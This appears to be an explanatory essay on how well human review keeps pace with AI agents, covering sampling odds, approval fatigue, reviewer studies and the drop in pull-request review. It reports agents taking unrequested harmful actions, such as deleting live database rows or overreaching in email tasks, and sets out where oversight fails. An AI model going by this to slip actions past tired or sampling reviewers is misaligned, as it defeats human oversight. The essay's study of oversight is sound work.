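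The ratio can be this high because the assistants don't watch the vehicles. A car sends a question to a shared pool of assistants, one of them answers within seconds, and the car decides whether to take the advice. What happens when nobody answers also matters. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the same inquiry that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person has responded. A busy assistant delays the passenger, but the car doesn't depend on the assistant to avoid a crash. Few coding agents have an equally safe default if a request goes unanswered when they are partway through changing a database.

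Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are in real time and adds staff or takes robotaxis out of service if necessary, which is in line with the queueing formula. But outsiders can't check how close any of these companies run to the limit. Waymo withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios and request frequency as confidential, and Senator Markey's office (2026) concluded that the industry showed "a stunning lack of transparency" about remote assistance.

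### Checking a sample

Auditing a random sample avoids both the queue and the cap on the number of agents. The chance of catching at least one of k bad actions is

P = 1 − (1 − f × d)^k

where f is the share of actions in the sample and d is the detection rate for the actions the reviewer does read. The formula assumes that each action has the same chance of being in the sample, and that whether the reviewer catches one bad action has no bearing on whether they catch another.

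Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer reads 1% of an agent's actions and catches half of the bad ones they read. The reviewer then has a 0.5% chance of catching any single bad action. If the agent makes the same mistake a hundred times, the chance of catching it at least once is about 39%. The chance reaches 95% after about 600 repetitions. On average, the reviewer first catches the mistake on its 200th occurrence.

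This may be acceptable for a repeated fault that does little harm each time. If an agent keeps putting dates in the wrong format, the sample only has to include one case for somebody to notice the fault, correct the instructions, and then search the old files and repair them.

None of this helps with a single irreversible act. If the agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, the reviewer has a 0.5% chance of noticing the deletion in the sample. Reading every action afterwards would raise that chance to only 50%, and noticing the deletion would not restore the data.

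Reviewers could use the same hours better by checking irreversible actions before they run. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, so a 1% sample means 100 reviews. At Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%, about 80 of the 10,000 would be irreversible. If a person checks those 80 beforehand and still catches half of the bad ones, a destructive action has a 50% chance of being stopped. This gives much better protection than the sample, with slightly less reading. However, the agent has to wait for an answer 80 times a day, and something has to identify the right 80 actions first.

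Assuming that detections are independent can overstate the chance that a sample will reveal a fault. A reviewer may miss the same kind of fault every time, as with the shifted labels in the fly laboratory, which looked normal on the plot. Suppose half of all kinds of fault are invisible to this reviewer and the other half are obvious. The average detection rate is 50%. For a fault that happens 1,000 times, the formula gives a 99% chance of discovery, but the real chance is about 50%, because the reviewer either recognises that kind of fault or never does. A larger sample won't help much, but a second reviewer with different training might.

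### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini and colleagues expect sampling to become inevitable, because the amount of agent work grows with computing power and the number of expert reviewers doesn't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, in which AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, builds a model of the whole economy on this difference. Every task in the model has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In slightly simplified notation,

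cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / E

The tasks run from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest. K stands for computing power combined with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. The cost to verify depends on the expert's wage w, the time t until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and the expert's experience E. The time t is milliseconds for some coding errors, which a compiler reveals, and can be years for a venture capital investment.

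A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than the human wage, and it verifies the result if checking costs less than B, the most the firm is willing to spend on it. Tasks that pass both tests form what Catalini and colleagues call the safe industrial zone. Those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify form the runaway risk zone. People keep the tasks that agents cannot do for less than the human wage.

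As K grows, the cost to automate falls for every task, and eventually agents can do all of them more cheaply than people. The cost to verify does not depend on K, so it stays the same or falls slowly as people find better ways to check. It may even rise, because the model assumes that experts gain experience by doing routine work, which agents take over first. When experts correct an agent, their corrections also become training data that make the next task cheaper to automate.

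In a hypothetical economy of ten equally important tasks, agents can do four more cheaply than people can. People can afford to verify five of the ten, but only three of those are among the agents' four, so one of the agents' tasks goes unverified. A few years later, agents can do nine of the ten. People can still afford to verify only five, all of them now among the nine, so four go unverified.

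Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks agents can do affordably minus the share people can verify affordably. In the example, it rises from −0.1 to 0.4. The gap can mislead, because at −0.1 it is negative even though one task done by agents already goes unverified. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and say that the risk comes from the unverified work itself.

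Firms still have good reason to release this work, because they keep the savings from deploying an unverified agent and often bear only part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for expert review where failure is expensive for them, as in healthcare or finance, and to skip it where the harm is spread thinly or appears late. An article from MIT Sloan, where Catalini works, gives the example of software, which often ships unchecked because there is more code than anyone can realistically check.

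The paper writes the resulting harm as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of agent work deployed and s is the share of it that people can verify. The Greek letter τ (tau) is alignment, meaning how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people want, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose τ is 0.9 in the invented economy. With 1,000 hours of agent work, three-quarters of it verifiable, X is 25 hours. If the work grows to 10,000 hours and the verifiable share falls to five-ninths, X is about 444 hours. The work has grown tenfold and the harm almost eighteenfold. Someone who wanted to keep X at 25 would have to limit deployment to about 560 hours, less than at the start.

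In this model, the shortage of reviewers slows the growth of useful output but not of activity, whereas in the queue, unreviewed work waits.

The conclusion that the gap widens depends on verification staying tied to human time, an assumption that comes largely from how the paper defines its terms. Once a check becomes fully measurable, as when a program has to pass a unit test (an automatic test of one small piece of code), the paper reclassifies it as execution. Verification is then whatever people still have to judge for themselves, and it depends on human time only because the definition removes everything else. It is unclear how large that remainder is and how fast it shrinks. If new automatic checks arrive as quickly as new agent abilities, the gap needn't widen.

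The formula for the cost to verify is also open to doubt. It multiplies the expert's wage by the whole time until the outcome is known, so approving a five-year investment costs five years of the expert's salary. Catalini and colleagues defend this by saying that the expert remains responsible for the result throughout. But a person can be responsible for 50 investments at once, just as one operator can look after several robots while each runs by itself. Responsibility for slow outcomes does cost something, but an insurer might price it at far less than five years' salary.

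The paper allows for some exceptions. People can check a mathematical proof or a predicted protein structure without knowing how the AI system found it, and better records of what agents do can shorten the time t. Catalini and colleagues also consider using AI to verify AI, which would let the cost of checking fall with computing power too. They object that the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, and they include a large penalty for this in the model. The penalty is an assumption, and experiments are needed to measure how well automated reviewers perform.

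The claim seems much easier to defend if it is limited to a given task and set of tools, where human checking will usually get cheaper more slowly than AI execution. Whether this adds up to a widening gap across the economy depends on quantities the paper doesn't estimate. For example, it treats wages and checking budgets as given, although a shortage of experts should raise their pay and attract more people to the work.

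Catalini and colleagues describe their predictions as testable, but no one has yet tested them empirically. The paper supports them with proofs, illustrative curves and other researchers' findings that are consistent with them. One is a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The model predicts such a fall if firms stop hiring juniors to do routine work, but the finding doesn't show that the next generation of experts will be worse at checking. A direct test would follow the same kinds of task for several years and record what each costs to do, what it costs to verify, and how much of the agents' work is used unchecked.

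## How well people review when there is much to review

A reviewer who catches half of the bad actions, as in the sampling examples, would be doing far better than Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts and refused it in only 13.6% of cases. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not that their answers to the prompts were what mattered. (Approving the command did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.)

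The company also gave the same commands to the automated check behind auto mode, which blocked 937 of them and missed 116. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed.

With so many testers, chance can't explain the low figure; the 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 16%. It is less clear how far the result applies to developers at work. Anthropic sells the automated check and published the study in the announcement that made the check the default, so it had a commercial interest in people doing badly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own at stake, and some may have assumed, correctly, that no command there could do real damage. They also saw only requests to run commands, so the study doesn't measure how well people review plans or finished code.

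Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or how it decided when the dangerous one would appear. Refusals fell from about 17% to 5% over a session. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to get through 50 prompts before the dangerous command appeared, part of that fall would be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But flagged sessions aren't typical, and because users choose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under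 a standing rule, without anyone seeing a prompt.

People reviewed much better in a study with no connection to Anthropic, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 34 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel, allowing or denying each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. On average, participants blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

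Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described familiar actions in plain language, and seven in 18 involved overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. The detection rate also varied widely between actions. Of the 34 participants, 27 stopped the assistant from announcing publicly that the user was travelling, but only four stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would want it to do. A detection rate measured on one kind of item therefore may not apply to another.

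### What an approval rate leaves out

Outside an experiment, a company can easily count how often users approve an action, but not how often they should have. Suppose a user of a coding agent gets 1,000 permission prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands, and refuses 30. A careful user might refuse all ten dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones that weren't what they wanted, while a careless user might refuse one dangerous command and 29 harmless ones. Both would approve 97% of the prompts, the same rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code.

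Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that occurs when a person must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have named it as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that users may approve more and more requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, and not only because they trust the agent more.

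Claude Code users reject plans far more often (39%) than permission prompts, probably in part because they can compare a plan with what they want. A permission prompt usually shows a command, and the user has to work out its effect.

People sometimes can't review an agent's actions effectively. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (A few reports fall into both groups.) For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file `setup.py` contains, so reading the prompt for longer wouldn't show the user what the command will do.

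Approving a plan can't replace these prompts, since the agent may depart from the plan. But a prompt could describe an action's consequences, such as which files will be deleted and whether the user can recover them. *Let the Agent Do It?* also proposes that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable. Yan's prompts described the action and the data, recipient or amount involved. This may partly explain why his participants did better, though his study didn't test it separately.

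### Why attention fails

Psychologists were studying the same difficulty decades before coding agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated a process because the machine could control it better than a person could, and then asked the person to check that the machine was working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if the computer decides faster and takes more into account, the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

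Review is difficult partly because it requires vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Plant managers sometimes made operators keep a log so that they would look at the dials, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

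A developer who watches an agent's log scroll past for two hours is in much the same position as those operators. Approval prompts differ a little because they demand a response every few minutes, but the response can become as automatic as copying down a dial reading. This may have happened to the testers who had already answered 50 prompts.

People who don't do the work themselves also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is currently going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who had to take over suddenly from an automatic system could act only on minimal information. A developer who answers an AI agent's prompt while reading email hasn't had that time to prepare, and the agent may have changed a dozen files since they last looked.

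Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested it with a computer that monitored a simulated flight and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, and half of them had the aid. The aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better.

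Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid although other information contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and found the crews just as likely to make each kind of error. A second reviewer may therefore add less than a manager would expect, at least if both reviewers rely on the same aid. The study also found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

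Participants in a recent experiment with a coding agent made many errors of omission. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For another two, its code failed one of the automatic checks supplied with the task, and a comment explained the problem. For the remaining two, its code had a defect but passed every check. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

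Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time was a better indicator of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate failed reviews above successful ones.

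People probably missed these defects because a passing check made them feel they had finished. Neither the number of tasks nor the rarity of defects can explain the misses, since there were only six tasks and four contained a defect.

A visible failure may make people review more carefully, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came directly after a failed check, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they caught one of 11. The effect needs a larger test, because those 11 tasks came from only six people and, across the whole experiment, participants caught no more hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, it would be a problem for anyone supervising an agent that is nearly always right, because almost every defect would follow a run of correct work.

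### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage outlasts any one session because "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, good oversight depends on sustained attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and enough skill at the underlying task to recognise a mistake. People keep these abilities by using them, but an agent takes over the work that exercises them and leaves its user to approve the results, so the user gradually becomes less able to judge them.

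In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge feared that the plants depended on skills the next generation of operators would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Developers often train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. Mitchell and colleagues describe, but have not measured, a potential loop that Bainbridge's plants didn't have. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next review harder.

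Their evidence for lasting skill loss is suggestive but thin. The most relevant study they cite is a multicentre observational study of endoscopists after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. It concerns experts and a task that matters, but the researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. They also cite a preprint that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is little evidence of whether someone would notice a deleted database. For difficulties specific to agents, they rely partly on blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post. None of the studies they describe followed people overseeing agents and measured their detection rate over months.

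Dissanayake and colleagues' results support the premise that skill matters. Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. People with more experience of agents did no worse than the others, so the results give no evidence that using agents wears down skill. But with 36 participants, and no record of how good they were before they used agents, the study could easily have missed such a decline.

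Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them:

- A reviewer can write down their own view before seeing the agent's, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement.
- Agents can finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole, instead of interrupting at every step.
- Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.
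- The person who reviews the work shouldn't be someone who benefits from its approval, and shouldn't have a target for the volume they approve.
- Managers can plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them.

Managers could plant errors in the work under review to estimate what share of errors reviewers catch, which they can't learn from approval rates. Airport security already does this by projecting images of threats into X-ray scans of baggage. A reviewer who misses a planted error might need a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data to judge performance. The estimate may also not hold for other kinds of errors, since reviewers may become good at spotting the kind that managers think to plant.

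Several of the remedies take reviewer time. If writing down an independent view doubles the time each review takes, the same staff can cover only half as many items, though they may catch more of the bad ones. Training seems to take less time, but it did not reduce omission errors in the crew study, which is a reason not to depend on it.

One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. But most people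 who approve an agent's commands are never told which ones they should have refused. Some of the gain may also have come from practice rather than feedback, because every participant got the feedback and there was no comparison group.

### When sending fewer actions to a person catches more

Reviewer time is limited, so somebody has to decide which actions a person sees. Turan models this choice for a coding agent. A guard, consisting of fixed rules and a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically and the rest go to a person, whose reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of actions they have reviewed so far:

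r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of actions they can review with perfect reliability. Beyond C, reliability falls by a fixed amount with each review until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets the decline at 0.02 per review and the floor at 0.2. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, but has only a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

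A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the guard's threshold makes it miss fewer dangerous actions but gives the reviewer more to read. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25 (C = 25), the safest threshold sends 64% of actions to review, and 42% of the dangerous ones get through. If the reviewer sees everything, 57% get through. In Turan's set of 125 actions, 83 of which he labels dangerous, using the safest threshold instead of reviewing everything would give the reviewer 45 fewer actions to read and stop about 12 more dangerous ones. With a capacity of 50, fewer dangerous actions get through, but more still do when the reviewer reads everything (39%) than at the safest threshold (22%).

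Once the reviewer has reviewed more than 25 actions and is getting tired, each extra review lowers their reliability on every later one by two percentage points, until it reaches the floor. If the reviewer would currently catch 80% of dangerous actions and one dangerous action is still to come, an extra review is worth it only if the action in question has at least a 2.5% chance of being dangerous (0.02/0.8). With ten dangerous actions still to come, the chance would have to be at least 25%.

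Turan assumed the fatigue curve in this simulation, and if real reviewers tire more slowly, the safest policy might be to show them everything. He also used a small set of 125 actions, which he weighted towards hard cases and labelled himself. When he had a language model label them in the role of three different reviewers, it called 87 safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one, so the number of dangerous actions is also open to dispute.

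Anthropic's results cast particular doubt on the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Even if every tester had stayed as alert as at the start of a session, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Limiting the number of prompts can prevent only the mistakes that fatigue causes.

Yan's study came close to testing this idea on people. For a second group of participants, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and left ten for the person to decide, including all seven that overreached. A guard could hardly do better without refusing actions itself. Yet these participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw every action. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case Turan's model wouldn't predict a gain either.

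A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But when the assistant asked about an action that overreached, the group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who had set no rules and answered every prompt. The comparison isn't clean, because the group's own rules determined which actions they saw and some of them joined after random assignment had ended. They may also have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the danger.

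## Human review in software and AI development

The participants in these experiments had to answer every prompt, but a company with too much to review can also hire reviewers, let work wait, read each change more quickly, or stop requiring a person to read it. Software companies record when each pull request was opened, reviewed and merged, so researchers can see afterwards what a company did.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

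*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

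The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for all of the increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide changes using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that were not significant at the 5% level, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

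The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target just by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. Reviewers therefore had more and longer changes to read.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The table applies the study's percentages to a hypothetical 100 pull requests in early 2025 and to the 310 that would result from 3.1-fold growth.

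| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The number with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If a comment is a sign of careful reading, each reviewer did about as much careful reading as before, and the extra work went to quick approvals or to software. (A silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the measure is rough.)

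Changes that received a substantive human review took longer after the surge. Before it, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first saved work to the merge. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because a growing share merged without substantive human review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

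More reviewers would probably have shortened that queue, so human review was limiting the changes that required it. The company still reached its target in the tenth month because it could send work around its reviewers. A firm that needed a person to read every change, for example under a contract or a safety rule, would have had to hire more people or accept a smaller gain. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because this one was unusually keen on AI and had many new code repositories.

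### What a steady merge rate leaves out

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The merge rate depends on how strict the review is as well as on the quality of the code, so a manager couldn't conclude from it alone that the code was about as good as before.

The merge rate can stay steady while faulty changes become more common and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 15 of every 100 changes contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch and reject 60% of the faulty ones. They reject nine, so the merge rate is 91%, and six faulty changes get through. Later, 30 of every 100 changes are faulty, and the reviewers, who are now busier, catch only 30% of them. They still reject nine, so the merge rate is unchanged, but 21 faulty changes get through. If reviewers reject only what they catch, the merge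 rate is 1 − p × d, where p is the share of changes that are faulty and d is the share of those that reviewers catch. It therefore stays the same if p and d are both constant, or if a rise in one offsets a fall in the other.

The fall to 85% is hard to interpret for the same reason. It means the share of unmerged changes rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more changes, or developers may have abandoned more attempts because each one now took so little effort.

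Quality is easier to judge from what happens after a merge. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the week after merging AI-written code, developers opened more bug fixes, but they also opened about as many additional new features. This suggests that they were busier in general rather than spending their time on repairs.

These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about faults that take months to appear. Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and that may happen less often when fewer people read the code. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 2.1-fold for new features. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

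### Review in public AI projects

One company's choices may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looked for similar changes in public code on GitHub, where most open-source developers share their work. It compared the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026 across 2,135 repositories (collections of code) from 224 organisations that develop AI.

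Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use by looking for traces that the tools leave behind. Some tools add a line such as "Generated with Claude Code" to the description of a change. Some agents open pull requests from their own accounts, and others create branches whose names start with the name of the tool. The researchers found no such traces in early 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 they found them in 17% of pull requests. The real share is higher, because many tools leave no trace and some projects erase the traces when they merge, so the pull requests counted as "non-AI" include some that AI wrote.

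Human review held up better here than at He and colleagues' company. People other than the author reviewed about 78% of non-AI pull requests in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. They reviewed 71% of pull requests with detected AI use in June 2026, and the gap between the two groups was typically about eight percentage points over the period.

This gap depends on how the repositories are weighted. The figures above count every pull request equally, so a few very busy repositories have a large influence. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors instead, people reviewed 78% of each group in June 2026. AI-written changes therefore seem to get less review mainly in the few repositories that produce very many of them.

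Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts fleet operators, but selected them by volume without checking whether they used AI. The accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the share of their work that a person reviewed fell from about half to 20%. But in repositories that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' work in June 2026, so most of the fall came from repositories that were new or had previously been quiet.

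Reviewers also left fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024 they left about four per thousand lines. By June 2026 this had fallen to 1.8 for non-AI pull requests and 1.4 for those with detected AI use. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reduced attention, but part of the fall comes from pull requests getting longer. Their monthly figures imply that the average reviewed non-AI pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.5 to 1.1. Reviewers may also have had less to say if an automated reviewer had already pointed out the obvious faults.

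### Asking developers to explain the work

A count of reviews or comments can't show whether anyone understood the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this directly with a comprehension audit, in which an independent expert picks a piece of research or software at an AI company and questions the people responsible for it. The meeting is held at short notice and lasts up to about ninety minutes. The developers can use AI to find and display the work, but not to answer questions.

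The team has to explain how the system is designed, what the code does in unusual cases and why they made the main decisions. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't. At least one person in the room has to give an adequate answer to each important question. If nobody can, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team can answer the question.

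The paper illustrates this with an invented case. A team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team's leader says the system leaves out any run that stops early. A colleague reads the code and finds that it fills in missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be promoted. People had reviewed every pull request and the code had passed all its automatic checks, but the team would fail the audit because nobody knew how the system worked in a case that mattered.

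The number of audits a company needs depends on how common such failures are. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one project in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. About 45 auditor hours per audit would be far too much for a pull request but may be reasonable for a project made up of hundreds of them.

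No AI company has yet tried auditing how well a team understands its system. Such audits would not replace review, because a team could understand its system well and still overlook a fault in one change. They could, however, show when developers keep approving changes to a system they no longer understand.

### Anthropic's account of its own bottleneck

AI companies have given more of their programming to agents than most companies have. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude was writing more than 80% of it by then. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the number of lines, not their value. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure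 was somewhat lower.

Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck, but it gives no supporting figures, such as how long changes wait for review or how many reviewers it has. Elsewhere in the same document, it says review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude. These statements can both be true if review already causes delays in some places but does not yet limit the pace of the whole company.

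The eightfold figure itself suggests that human review has changed. Suppose an engineer used to spend five hours of a 40-hour week reviewing code. If everyone produces eight times as much and the engineer reads it as carefully as before, review takes all 40 hours. So either Anthropic's engineers used to spend less than an eighth of their time on review, or the average line now gets less human attention. (AI-written code could also be quicker to read, but the developers in the interviews described earlier found the opposite.)

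Anthropic now has an automated reviewer that reads proposed code changes before they merge. A test on old code showed that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website for Claude. Automated review can therefore find faults that people missed, but the test did not measure how many of the faults that people catch would get past the automated reviewer.

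Some of the new work would be very slow to check by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. If each fix took 15 minutes to read, one reviewer would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read 800 of them. That is far less than four years, but the company would have to wait five weeks or assign several reviewers.

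### What eight times as much code means for research

Writing code is only part of AI research. In a note from July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to work out how much faster research becomes when code output rises eightfold. His simplest model is

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. U is the researcher uplift, meaning how many times faster a researcher would have to do everything to get the same benefit. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.8.

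If coding were half of a fixed job, Amdahl's law would cap the gain from faster coding at twofold. Kwa's model allows more because researchers can change how they work, for example by running a quick experiment instead of reasoning through a question. He also points out that if research always needed code and other work in the same proportions, code output could at most have doubled. Since it rose eightfold, either code can partly replace other work or researchers are producing a lot of code that their research doesn't need.

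The second possibility could undermine the estimate. In an earlier METR experiment with 2025 tools, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's line counts to a similar degree, the uplift falls to roughly twofold. Researchers may also be building things they would not have bothered to write by hand, which the economist Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks". One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Some people may enjoy coding with AI and do more of it than their research needs. Allowing for all this, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5-fold.

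His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of the result has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than eight. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa which employees the average describes. They disagree mostly about how much of the new code is useful. Someone with access to Anthropic's code could investigate this by reading a sample.

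A large uplift for researchers would speed up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that multiplies the labour speed-up, raised to the power of 0.55, by the increase in computing power, raised to the power of 0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and making it twice as fast requires an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement for doubling at about five. Anthropic has said it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which would be about forty if Anthropic means its employees' fourfold estimate. Redwood Research strongly doubts that so much would be necessary. The wide range of these estimates shows how little is known about how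 far faster work can make up for a shortage of computing power.

### How much of the research agents do

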